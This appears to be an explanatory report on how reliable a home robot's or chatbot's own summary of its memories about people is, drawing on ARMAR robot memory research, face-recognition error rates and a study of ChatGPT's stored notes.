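# How far to trust a robot's own summary of what it has recorded about people

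## What a robot's summary of its own records consists of

A home robot has cameras, microphones and usually some way of moving around the rooms where people live. To be useful beyond a single errand, it needs a memory of things like where the cups go, who lives in the house and what somebody asked for last week. Many recent research robots pair that memory with a large language model (a neural network that produces text), so a resident can ask what the robot has recorded about the family and get a list in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have a settings page where users can see what has been recorded about them. This report calls both the robot's reply and the text on that page a *summary*.

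A summary is newly written text, not a printout of the memory. According to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, Gemini generates its bulleted list of major details when the user opens the page. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the ChatGPT equivalent as a high-level view that may omit details. A robot needs much more processing to get from an event to a sentence about it, because it starts from pictures and sound, while a chatbot starts mostly from typed words.

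### From the sensor to the sentence

ARMAR-7, a humanoid household robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has one of the better-documented robot memories. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about the robot's past using its *episodic memory*, a time-stamped store of what the robot perceived and did. Turning the contents of such a memory into sentences is called *verbalization*.

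The lowest layer is the *sensor record*, which holds the raw images, sound and position data. Data can be missing even here, sometimes because the robot was facing the other way and sometimes because the data was not kept. Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues, who built memory software for the ARMAR robots, argue in *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (2022) that a humanoid cannot store everything its sensors produce. Their software's long-term memory can drop entries that arrive too often or closely resemble others, and it compresses the rest. Later, while the robot is idle, a neural network converts older entries into a compact numerical code. When a program asks for one of those entries, the system returns a reconstruction decoded from that code.

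Next, software detects the objects in each image and builds a scene graph, which lists the objects and their relations to one another (the cup is on the table). The scene graph makes claims about the image, and they can be wrong. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), who built a successor system for the same robot, warn in *Learning to Forget* that an object misrecognized at this level may carry through into the higher-level summaries. Software can also misidentify people. The memory system in *EgoMem* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), designed for robots and other devices that watch and listen continuously, compares the face in view with those of known users and picks the nearest. If the distance is below 0.3, the system treats the person as that user; otherwise it treats them as someone new. A stranger whose face is at a distance of 0.29 from a resident's could end up in the resident's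 profile, along with whatever the stranger talks about.

The robot turns the objects, actions and speech it recognizes into *stored notes*, the pieces of text or data about a person that it keeps between sessions. ARMAR-7's system starts a new event whenever the scene, the action or the goal changes, or when somebody speaks, and fills in a template sentence for it. A language model then groups the entries and summarizes each group, then summarizes those summaries, until a single entry covers the robot's whole history. Other designs are simpler. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a robot that keeps lasting facts about its user in curated text files and day-to-day context in dated notes. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), the notes are short statements of what each user has learned about the robot.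 A new statement replaces an old one if a numerical measure rates them as similar enough, so the old wording is lost even if the two meant different things.

Writing a note requires guessing what will matter later. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, tested what such notes keep by simulating households in which one resident falls ill, stays at home for ten days and recovers. The robot had to find objects, and nobody told it about the illness. Each night a language model revised the robot's written notes about the home. A week after the recovery, the notes from the three note-writing methods included 426 that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. None of the 426 mentioned that anyone had been sick. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the cause to one method, but a later update removed it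 in seven of eight runs.

The raw sightings, which include the names of the people in each room, held more information than the notes. A robot that chose rooms from the sightings alone looked in the right room first 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the better of the two methods that had only notes. Adding notes to the sightings made no measurable difference. A resident who read the notes would therefore have learned little about what made the robot good at its job, and nothing about an illness that the sightings might well reveal by showing one person at home for ten days in a row.

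Rewriting notes can introduce errors as well as lose details. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that the model GPT-5.4 could already solve and had it write lessons from the correct solutions, revising them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, the model solved 52.6% of the same puzzles using its lessons, which had lost useful details and gained false rules. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. Because the lessons were about puzzles, the result applies to notes about a family only by analogy.

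To answer a question, the language model reads only part of the store. On ARMAR-7 it starts with only the top summary in view and opens the branches that look relevant, if necessary down to the images, which it can pass to a second model that answers questions about pictures. It can't use anything in a branch it doesn't open, and most of ARMAR-7's wrong answers involved this step. The 2026 successor also puts some material out of reach by design. Every entry has a default lifetime Δt, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation. When the lifetime runs out, a language model gives the entry a relevance score α and the system postpones the expiry by α·Δt. If the new expiry time has also passed, the system deletes the contents but keeps the time span and the first line of the entry's summary. The software that writes the higher-level summaries can read that line, but the software that answers questions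 can't.

Last, the model writes the answer. It may deliberately omit stored information. *HARMONI* (2026) describes a robot system that filters out sensitive or identifying information before it reaches a reply. The model may also write a fluent sentence that no stored record supports. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, divide chatbot memory into extraction, updating, retrieval and answering, and point out that a wrong final answer does not reveal which stage failed. On their simulated dialogues, every system they tested answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly, and much of the error came from extraction, which happens before any question is asked.

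To find the faulty link, a reader needs *provenance*, a record of which observation or conversation a statement came from. Peller-Konrad and colleagues give every entry in the robot's memory its own address, so that each processing step can include a reference to its input. They write that steps "ideally" do this, so some may not.

### What no list of notes contains

Suppose the family could inspect every written note. Information about them could still sit in other places.

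Some of a robot's records are numbers rather than readable text, including face templates and search indexes. The system in *EgoMem* files each person's text profile under a face template of 512 numbers and another 256 numbers computed from the voice. The software uses these numbers to recognize people, though nobody could identify even a relative by reading them. *Not Forgotten* (2026) gives a humanoid robot head called Kim a search index in the form of a vector database, which represents memories as numbers so that software can find them by similarity of meaning. If a developer deletes a note but overlooks its index entry, the entry remains.

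The network that compresses old memories in the ARMAR software learns from the robot's recorded experience, so its weights, the numbers set during training, depend partly on what the robot has seen. Chen and colleagues note that memory stored in weights is hard to manage because nobody can explicitly look up, update or delete an item in it.

*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. When EgoMem recognizes someone, it loads that person's profile into the dialogue model, which caches the resulting activations and uses them at every step of the conversation. They affect what the robot says next but do not appear in the notes.

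### Eight lines from an invented robot

Take an invented case. A family asks its home robot what it has recorded about them, and the robot gives this list:

1. Anna was in the kitchen at 07:40 yesterday.
2. Ben takes blood-pressure tablets.
3. Ben is anxious about work.
4. I keep no images of faces.
5. I have recorded nothing about visitors.
6. I stayed in the hall because Ben asked for quiet.
7. I will not share this outside the household.
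8. I am unsure whether Sunday's visitor was Clara.

All eight claims have the same even tone, but they are of six different kinds, and evidence that would settle one kind is often useless for another.

| Kind of claim | Lines | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 1 | The camera frame with its time stamp, or Anna |
| Inference | 2, 3 | The sighting or remark behind it, and Ben |
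| Contents of the store | 4, 5 | A search of the whole store by someone with access to it |
| Reason | 6 | A log of inputs and commands from that evening, and a rerun without the request |
| Intention | 7 | What the robot and its connected services actually send, over time |
| Present internal state | 8 | The numbers inside the recognition software or the model |

Line 2 may be a report or a guess, depending on its source. If Ben told the robot about the tablets, it repeats his remark. If the camera recorded a box on a nightstand, "takes" is a guess, and the box could be someone else's. Line 3 is even further from what the robot recorded, since no sensor detects anxiety about work. The robot may be relying on a voice recording or a late night at the desk, and Ben is a better authority than either.

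Lines 4 and 5 each claim that something is absent from a store. One counterexample would disprove either claim, but confirming it means searching everything, including templates and indexes. Line 5 is already doubtful, because a robot with nothing on record about visitors would have no Sunday visitor to be unsure about. Checking the lines against one another takes almost no effort and is worth doing first.

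To assess line 6, we need to know what the robot would have done if Ben had not made his request. Wang and Srivastava ran this kind of test on their simulated robots. Their simplest method, which only lists the rooms where the robot has seen each object, coped better when the illness came back than it had the first time. When they deleted every sighting from the first illness and replayed the run, the improvement disappeared, so the stored sightings had produced it. With a good enough log, one could replay the evening in the hall without Ben's request in much the same way.

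Line 7 concerns the future, so no existing record can confirm it. The language model that writes the promise may also have no control over the component that uploads data. Line 8 expresses doubt, but EgoMem's face rule has only two outcomes, a known user or a new one. If a robot with a rule like that printed line 8, the doubt would have to come from somewhere else. Perhaps another component passed the distance along, or perhaps the model just wrote a polite hedge.

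### Accurate, complete, faithful, grounded

A line can be *accurate* about the world or about the store it describes, and the difference matters. Suppose the robot mistook Anna's sister for Anna and recorded that Anna was in the kitchen at 07:40. Line 1 is then accurate about the store but wrong about who was in the kitchen.

A summary is *complete* if it leaves out nothing of the kind it claims to cover. If the robot holds no image files but has a face template for every member of the family, line 4 is accurate but incomplete as an account of what the robot keeps about faces. Chen and colleagues score the two properties separately. Their recall is the number of facts a system stored correctly divided by the number it should have stored, and other measures rate whether the notes it did store are right. Memobase, one of the chatbot memory systems they tested, stored 14.6% of the facts it should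 have in the shorter set of dialogues, yet its notes on the facts they were looking for scored 92.2% for correctness. Someone who checked only those notes would greatly overestimate how well Memobase records facts.

A stated reason is *faithful* if it matches what produced the behaviour. Line 6 may be accurate that Ben asked for quiet and that the robot stayed in the hall, but its stated reason is unfaithful if the robot stayed because a chair was blocking the door. The model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes as reasoning before it answers or acts, is also generated text, so it may be unfaithful too. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which such explanations diverged from the underlying computation.

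A self-report is *grounded* if the internal state it describes causes it. Line 8 could be ungrounded but accurate by luck, for example if the match with Clara was borderline but the model writes "I am unsure" about every visitor, whatever the score. If the line were grounded, its wording would change when the score changed. For a stored note, the simpler question is whether its source supports it, and provenance is enough to answer that.

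### Which check comes first

A checker starts with the lines about people, first what the robot perceived and then what it stored. A witness or a camera frame can settle many of these. The harder lines also depend on them, since there is little point in testing whether Ben's request kept the robot in the hall before finding out whether Ben made one. Omissions come next, and to find them the checker needs some way to examine the store other than through the summary. Stated reasons and intentions follow, and these take longer because the checker has to compare them with the robot's behaviour over repeated trials. Reports of internal state come last, and the checker tests them by questioning the model under controlled conditions and then by reading its activations directly. At every stage it helps to have a record that the robot's language model did not write, though a resident may need to use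 the law to get one.

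## How a robot turns what it sees into statements about people

Of the eight lines on the invented robot's list, "Anna was in the kitchen at 07:40 yesterday" looks the easiest to believe. Researchers have built several quite different kinds of software that could produce such a sentence, and the kind the robot runs affects how the sentence might be wrong and whether anyone could find out. Most of the systems below come from Karlsruhe and its ARMAR robots, which makes the designs easier to compare but means the figures describe only a few machines.

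### Sentence templates filled from a log

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) describes the oldest and most literal of these designs. A program runs alongside the kitchen robot ARMAR-III and adds an entry to a log file whenever something significant happens. An action's entry contains its name, its details (which hand, which place, which object) and its start and stop times. When a user asks what the robot did, the program finds the matching entries and uses them to fill the blanks in a prepared sentence, such as "I picked up green cup on the sink with my right hand."

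A system like this can only produce statements it has templates for, and it has none for a visitor or a mood, so it can't make one up. Its errors come from the rules that fill the log and the blanks in the templates. For example, the software logs a grasp when the robot's finger joints close by more than a set amount, so it would presumably also log one when the hand closed on air.

To name a place, the software replaces each position with the nearest landmark on a map that somebody entered by hand. In one printed example, the robot reports moving its right hand from the centre of the table to a corner "for a total of 44.345375 mm". On the map in the same paper, those two landmarks are about 80 cm apart. The hand had probably crossed the line where the nearest landmark changes, so the template described a four-centimetre movement as one from the centre to the corner. Similarly, the software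 could report that a person standing in a doorway is in the wrong room.

The mismatch is easy to spot because every sentence can be traced to a timestamped log entry. Tracing a sentence this way doesn't show whether the log itself is accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested the system only in a simulator, which they chose to rule out errors of perception and movement.

### Networks trained on recorded episodes

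Four years later, Bärmann, Peller-Konrad and colleagues, in *Deep Episodic Memory for Verbalization of Robot Experience*, used neural networks for the whole process. Their recorder takes a snapshot every five seconds, or sooner if the robot's action changes. Each snapshot includes the time, the current task, detected objects, the positions of the robot and any people, and a compressed camera image. A network turns each snapshot into a list of numbers called a vector. The system keeps the vectors as its episodic memory and discards the raw stream. When someone asks a question, a second network processes it together with the vectors and writes an answer word by word.

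The system answered 54% of machine-generated questions fully correctly with one episode in memory, 37% with two and 23% with ten. The researchers also trained a version that never received episode data and had to guess from the question alone. It got about 20% fully right, about three percentage points below the system with ten episodes in memory, and roughly another half partly right. About 59% of its answers were the same sentence, about a failed attempt to move some juice and a red cup to the countertop.

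Household life is repetitive. "Anna was in the kitchen in the morning" is true on most days in many homes, whatever the robot has stored, so the robot could get it right by guessing. A statement that is hard to guess is a better test of the robot's memory.

The system did much worse when people wrote the questions. On 50 such questions about simulated episodes, one version gave 7 correct answers and 23 irrelevant ones. On a real robot, 9 of 13 answers to questions people wrote were irrelevant.

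This design is also the hardest to trace, because nobody can read the vectors and the original snapshots are gone. During training, another network learned to reconstruct times and object names from the vectors, but those reconstructions are also generated and could be wrong, and an invented detail would look the same as a recorded one.

### A tree that a language model searches

The ARMAR-7 memory tree keeps the memory in readable form. Bärmann and colleagues ran the 2024 design on recordings from the robot to compare it with its 2026 successor. The older design answered 38% of questions fully correctly and 53% at least partly correctly.

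The search can miss the right branch, but details can also change before it starts, whenever a language model condenses several entries into one. In one published example from the successor, five entries record a simulated robot opening a microwave, putting a potato in, closing the door, switching the microwave on and switching it off. The model condenses them to "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave", which is reasonable because the observations also list the potato as cooked. But suppose the entries showed Anna opening the medicine cabinet, filling a glass and closing the cabinet. The model could condense them in the same way to "Anna took her tablets", even though the robot had not seen her take anything.

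The higher levels may also leave out people in the background, because the summarizing model is instructed to concentrate on the robot's own main activity. During a live trial, a user asked ARMAR-7 whom it had met recently, and it answered that it had met "a human in the kitchen".

The answer can be wrong even if the tree is right. Each question starts a separate search that has no access to earlier answers, so the answers can conflict. In one published transcript, a user asked ARMAR-7 whether it had reached the fridge, and it said no. Asked why, it said it had never tried. When the user combined the two questions, it said that it had stopped on the way and that the history contained no reason. The second and third answers can't both be true. Asking the same question in different words is therefore a quick way to check an answer, though two answers that agree could still contain the same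 mistake.

In principle, someone checking a summary can trace it through the entries below it to an image. But the answers in the published transcripts don't include the branch they came from, so someone with access to the tree would have to find it.

### Fixed search steps

Plewnia and Asfour, in *Combining Episodic Memory and LLMs for the Verbalization of Robot Experiences*, use a language model for much less. Suppose a user asks, "Which objects did you see in the dishwasher the last time you opened it?" A small language model matches this to a stored question pattern and extracts the variable parts, "in the dishwasher" and "open the dishwasher". Ordinary program code then does the rest:

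1. **Selection** picks the parts of the memory that could hold the answer, here the history of actions and the record of scenes.
2. **Search** sets the order for going through the entries. "The last time" means starting with the newest. Other options start with the oldest, look only at the current entry, or cover a given period.
3. **Evaluation** tests each entry and extracts the answer. In this case it runs twice, first to find when the robot last opened the dishwasher and then to list the objects in a scene recorded close to that time.

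The objects go into a prepared answer sentence. If no stored pattern fits a question, a larger model writes a new pattern and the code to answer the question.

The system answered 89.4% of questions about ARMAR-7's household tasks correctly when an expert corrected or wrote the search code where necessary, and 53.1% without that help. The expert was one of the researchers, and a family is unlikely to have access to someone with those skills. The questions covered 17 types, and fully automatic code failed on every question in the four most complex types, including questions about what the robot did before or after another action.

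Plewnia and Asfour also report that their system used 97% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, than a system that leaves everything to a language model. They also tested the 2024 memory tree on 12 types of question. It gave five fully correct answers and two that mixed correct and false information. Their own system produced four correct sets of search code on the first attempt and five more after small repairs. They argue that their system avoids mixed answers because it either finds the data or fails without adding anything.

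That is an advantage for someone checking a list, but it only covers the step from memory to sentence. If the scene record contains a cup that was never there, the template will report the cup. The software can also pick a scene from just before or after the right moment, or mistake a "when" question for a "where" question. A developer can easily trace an answer, since the code works on particular time-stamped entries. None of the 17 question types was as open as "What have you recorded about us?" The researchers left out questions about people because the robot had no face recognition at that stage.

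A more recent project, described in *Learning to Live* (2026), gives free-text descriptions a similar kind of provenance. It built a memory from 24 hours of video from an A3 Ultra robot in an office building. The descriptions keep their time stamps and references to the supporting frames, so someone with a question can go back to the original observation. A language model then links the people, objects and places in half-hour blocks. A frame can show that somebody left a jacket on a chair, but a checker would need to look at more than one frame to tell whether the system has linked that person to the right name.

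### Forgetting on purpose

References to frames help only while the frames exist, and a robot that runs for months has to delete some of its data. Plewnia, Ternava and Asfour argue in *Beyond Recall* that a robot's memory must forget selectively to avoid overload and unnecessary computing. One approach is to move data into long-term storage only when it contains something new, which Plewnia, Peller-Konrad and Asfour tested in 2024 in *Forgetting in Robotic Episodic Long-Term Memory*. This could leave gaps in the record of a routine. If 20 of Anna's breakfasts look alike to the software, it may store only a few of them. Each record would be accurate, but a count of her mornings in the kitchen based on these records would be too low.

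In the 2026 ARMAR-7 system, entries near the top of the tree last longest. Above the level of single goals, the software multiplies the default lifetime by two, four and eight at successive levels. A parent entry also never expires before the entries below it. General statements therefore outlast the observations they came from. "Leonard often works in the kitchen" could remain after every sighting it was based on has expired, and nobody could then check whether those sightings supported it.

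Bärmann and colleagues tested how forgetting affects a robot's answers by asking two rounds of 50 questions about real ARMAR-7 recordings. They timed the first round so that the relevant details had already passed their default lifetime. The system answered 12% of the questions fully correctly, against 36% for the same system with forgetting switched off. After each answer, they told the robot that this sort of thing was worth remembering, and later they asked about a similar event. In this second round, the system scored 20% with forgetting and 22% without. When partly correct answers were also counted, it scored higher with forgetting, at 48% against 36%. The researchers reported that forgetting reduced memory use by 45% overall.

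Forgetting did much less harm once users had told the robot what mattered to them. A family's request for a full list is closer to the first round, because the list should include things nobody thought to mention.

The robot keeps a numbered list of plain-English rules about what it has learned is relevant to remember. The rules in the published examples include keeping the exact times when the robot sees someone and when it sees the medicine. A checker should ask for this list, since it shows what the robot is trying to retain about people and is much shorter than the memory itself. The list can also change quickly, so one person's remark can affect what the robot keeps about everybody else. In the live trial, after ARMAR-7 failed to name the people it had met, the user remarked that this would have been important. On a later occasion the robot named Leonard, the room, the date and the time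 of day. The researchers warn that the language model editing the rules may invent or delete some, and they have no solution yet for users who want different things remembered.

The answer also depends on when someone asks. ARMAR-7's tree lagged events by 47 seconds on average and 7.2 minutes at worst, and most deletion happened at night, so the same question could get a fuller answer in the evening than at breakfast. Out-of-date notes may also explain part of an earlier result. In Wang and Srivastava's household simulations, even a simple record of where each object was last seen, with no language model, beat both note-only methods when the record was updated after every room the robot opened and the notes only once a night. When the record was also updated nightly, it matched the better of the two methods.

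### The ARMAR-7 person study

ARMAR-7 later acquired face recognition. In 2026, Plewnia and Asfour, in *Who Was Where*, extended their search-step system to questions such as "Where did you last see Joana?" This is the closest published test of a sentence like line 1. The processing runs as follows:

1. **Pose detection.** A program called OpenPose finds human bodies in the camera picture. With the camera's depth measurements, the software calculates where each body is in the room.
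2. **Face recognition.** About ten times a second, a second program, InsightFace, looks for faces and compares them with stored photographs. Everyone the robot knows has a profile with at least one such headshot.
3. **Person instance.** The software combines the name, the position and the time into one record, called a person instance. OpenPose also gives each body a tracking number, so the record can follow someone who turns away from the camera.
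4. **Place.** The software works out which room the position is in, which piece of furniture is nearest and how far away it is.
5. **Answer.** The search code fetches the most recent record for the person and fills in a template, for example "I have last seen Joana in the kitchen, close to the fridge."

Each step depends on the one before. If face recognition picks the wrong name, that name may stay attached to the person's tracking number as they move around the room, and every later step can work perfectly without correcting the error.

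The researchers tested the system in a laboratory with a kitchen, a living room and a dining area. They asked 40 questions about eight people, each within two hours of the robot's last sighting of that person, and compared the answers by hand with what had happened. The robot's memory covered two weeks.

| Result | Answers out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Room and nearby object both right | 19 | 47.5% |
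| Room right, no object given | 18 | 45% |
| Room right, object wrong | 1 | 2.5% |
| Location wrong | 2 | 5% |

Of the 40 answers, 38 named the right room. This is a good result, though every question was about where somebody had been. Nearly half the answers left out the nearby object, but an answer that gives only the room is still accurate.

Two errors are too few to pin down the error rate, though. The usual quick formula for a 95% interval would put its lower end below zero, which makes no sense for a rate. Wilson's method, which behaves better with small counts, uses

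(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed error rate (0.05), n is the number of questions (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 1.4% to 16.5%. The true rate of wrong locations in that laboratory could plausibly be one in 70 or one in six. Even this may be too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 questions as independent. With only eight people, one person whose face the robot often confused could have accounted for both errors.

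#### People who were not there

Face recognition caused the most trouble. Plewnia and Asfour report that it occasionally detected people when nobody was present, which led to wrong answers.

A detector that checks for faces ten times a second has 36,000 chances an hour to record someone who isn't there. If one check in a million falsely matched someone on file, a rate chosen only for illustration, a robot running around the clock would record a false sighting about once a day. Such errors would do more harm than their rarity suggests, because the system answers from the most recent record. If Anna left the kitchen at 07:40 and the robot falsely recorded her in the empty hall at 07:52, it would report that she was in the hall, however many correct sightings came before.

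The score out of 40 doesn't measure how often the robot records people who weren't there. All the questions were about people it had seen, so a false record of anyone else would have gone unnoticed unless a question happened to reveal it. Measuring the problem would require leaving the robot in empty rooms and counting the people it recorded.

The robot's answers don't show how certain a match is. Some face matches are closer than others, but the published templates leave that information out, so a doubtful match and an obvious one both produce "I have last seen Joana in the living room." The researchers list conveying uncertainty about identity and location as future work. Until a robot does this, its confident wording is no guide to how good the match was.

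#### From the laboratory to a home

The study covered people whose headshots the robot had on file, so it doesn't show how often the robot would give a resident's name to a visitor it doesn't know. Siblings who look alike would be harder to tell apart than most colleagues, and a child's face may change faster than anyone replaces the photograph. Mirrors, family portraits and televisions in a home also show faces where no person is standing. Line 1 is about yesterday, which is outside the two-hour limit, and the robot may have deleted some of the evidence overnight. Any of these problems could push the error rate above the laboratory range, and nobody has published a figure for them on this system.

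### How the errors combine

For line 1 to be true, the robot must have recognized Anna, placed her in the right room and attached the right time. Suppose each of these steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all three are right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. One wrong line in seven is a lot for a sentence built from steps that each sound reliable. The 95% is an assumption for the sake of the example, although it happens to match the share of right rooms in the person study. That share already includes mistakes about identity, so it should not go into the sum again as if it described the location step alone.

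Errors in a real robot are unlikely to be independent. Poor light could spoil the face match and the position at once, and then the failures would overlap and more sentences would be entirely right. Line 1 would be right between 85% of the time, if the failures never overlapped, and 95%, if they overlapped completely. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the bottom of that range, so it is a fairly cautious assumption here.

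The same arithmetic applies to the whole list. If each of the eight lines is right 95% of the time, again independently, all eight will be right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so about one list in three will contain at least one error. With 14 lines, a list is more likely than not to contain an error. If each of the eight lines depended on three steps like those behind line 1, all eight would be right only about 29% of the time.

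One mistake can cause several errors in a list. If the robot has mistaken a visitor for Ben, the tablets, the worry about work and the request for quiet could all belong to the visitor. When errors share a cause in this way, fewer lists would contain errors than the 66% suggests, but a list with one error would probably contain several. A checker who finds a wrong line about Ben should recheck everything else the robot has attributed to him, starting with the sightings in which it identified him.

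## Checking whether the stored notes are right

A robot can recognize Ben, hear every word he says correctly and still store a false note about him, because a language model selects what to record. Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from chatbots, but a robot that takes notes on conversation uses the same kind of software, so it probably makes the same kinds of error. The error rates below may not apply in a home, where the robot also has to work out who is speaking.

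### How a model writes a note

Suppose Ben comes home and tells the robot, "I'm dreading the office tomorrow, and I still have to pick up the blood-pressure tablets." That night a language model searches the day's transcript for things worth keeping and selects this sentence. The notes have to make sense on their own months later, so the model fills in what Ben left out and writes "Ben takes blood-pressure tablets" and "Ben is anxious about work". But Ben didn't say whose tablets they were, and he was talking about only one day at the office.

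The model then compares the new notes with the old ones. It may add a note, replace one, or merge two that seem to be about the same thing, and later it may rewrite the whole collection. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracks notes through repeated rewriting. Changes in when an event happened, and in whether it was planned, uncertain or real, became much more common from round to round. In one example, the model turned some plans into an ongoing activity and joined separate facts into a relationship that the conversation didn't establish. The equivalent for Ben would be "Ben takes blood-pressure tablets because work makes him anxious."

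Models also invent notes outright. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this happened rarely in normal use and more often when a model made hundreds of updates in a row. A household robot could make that many updates in a few weeks.

On the simulated dialogues that Chen and colleagues used, no system scored above 62% for accuracy across all the notes it stored. Memobase, which did so well on the facts the researchers were looking for, scored 32.3% on this measure. The dialogues were deliberately difficult. In some of them, the assistant said something false about the user, who didn't correct it, and the researchers checked whether the false remark ended up in the notes. MemOS recorded more of the facts it should have than any other system, but it also stored about 55% of these false remarks in the shorter dialogues.

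### How notes go wrong

The model can file a fact about one person under another. When a user mentions what a sister or a colleague likes, the personal-assistant memory system described in *Reglos* (2026) records it as the user's own preference, which the paper reports as an unsolved problem. Shared first names also cause errors. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) examined the notes a memory system passes to the language model before it answers. In 223 of the simulated requests, the first name fitted more than one person, and in 145 of those the notes included a fact about the wrong one. A device that listens to a whole family can mistake one person's voice or face for another's, and *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) warns that the misfiled information can affect later replies.

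A stored note can present a passing remark as a lasting trait. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, who once mentioned to a chatbot that he was trying to lose weight. The chatbot then brought this up everywhere, even when he was looking for restaurants on a trip. His remark was true, but he had no plans to diet on that trip. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the lessons a model wrote could also lose the conditions under which they applied. A robot could likewise turn Ben's request for quiet on one evening into "Ben likes quiet".

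Notes also go out of date. Del Rosario had told the chatbot about his wife, and after they separated he had to tell it so that it would leave her out of a travel plan. No software could have detected this until he said so, but systems often miss a change even when the user announces it. On Chen and colleagues' shorter dialogues, the best system recorded 62.1% of such changes correctly and the worst 5.2%. Nearly all the failures were omissions, which left the old note in place.

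To replace an old note, the software has to recognize that a new statement is about the same thing. In Deng and Sinchaisri's main test, most facts changed at least once. When the software never replaced notes, 70.3% of the sets of notes it passed to the model contained an old value, usually alongside the current one. When it matched statements correctly, none of the 1,200 sets did. If the software matches too eagerly, it overwrites facts that are still true. When the researchers introduced false matches at a rate of 20%, the current fact was missing for 22.5% of requests. Matching is also hard in ordinary conversation. On a public set of chat histories, without a ready-made list of fact types, the models linked at most 6.2% of revisions to the facts they revised.

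Finally, the model can store a guess as a statement of fact. One ChatGPT user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." That's a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing a present for a friend. The note has the same form as one the user dictated, so nobody reading the list could tell it was a guess.

### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

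The Nirvana note comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 80 ChatGPT users who had requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated them for research. The copies contained 2,050 notes about 65 of the users and linked each note to the message that had triggered it, so the researchers could compare the two.

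They searched those messages for requests to store something, using words such as "remember" and "save", and found such requests behind 84 notes, or 4%. ChatGPT had started the other 96% on its own. The search words listed in the paper are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT started a similar share, 95.36%, of 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT logs. People who look through their notes will therefore probably find many they never asked for.

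About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. About 52% had psychological content, such as a wish, a belief or an emotion. One example records a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, similar to line 3 on the invented robot's list.

The language model GPT-4o did this labelling. To check its work on personal data, two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure. The psychological labels are more dependable, since the researchers and the model agreed on them 93% of the time.

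#### What "84% supported" means

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. They calculated the share of each note's words that also appeared in the user's history, and 84% is the average of those shares. The other 16% is the average share of words without a match, so it doesn't mean that 16% of the notes were false.

The history also included earlier notes, so a new note could score well by repeating an old mistake. The average fell to 63% when notes were compared only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they were compared only with the message that triggered the note. Matching words is also a crude test, because "Ben takes no tablets" would score almost as well as "Ben takes tablets" against a conversation in which Ben said he took them.

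A second test is more informative. GPT-4o read each note alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it:

| Rating | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The 65 people had an average of about 32 notes each. At these rates, about seven of the 32 would go beyond what the person had said, and about three of those seven would have weak or no support.

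Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 notes and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 93.7% of the time on average. Some notes were rated low even though ChatGPT hadn't made a mistake. In one case, a user asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. The note was rated unsupported because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files.

The ratings compare notes with conversations, so they can't show whether a note is true. A note that was once right but is now out of date would still count as supported, and so would a note about something a partner typed on a shared account. The users were a small group of volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Nearly all of them lived in the United States or Europe, and each needed to have had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT.

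ChatGPT's notes look much better here than the notes in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the researchers scored the two sets differently, and nobody had planted false remarks in the ChatGPT conversations. A robot listening to several people talk over one another might do worse than ChatGPT.

### Rewriting in the background

Most of the evidence from the donated notes also applies to an older memory design, in which ChatGPT wrote each note during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that design, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. That description is hard to reconcile with the finding that users had asked for only 4% of the notes.

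In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which builds ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations. OpenAI rebuilt it in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users now see a prose profile divided into areas such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts.

OpenAI's main aim was to keep memories current. In its example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. If the trip fell through and the user never mentioned it, a program that relied only on the date would replace a true note about a plan with a false claim that the user went. *Memory Is a Derivation* found that this kind of change increased with each round of rewriting.

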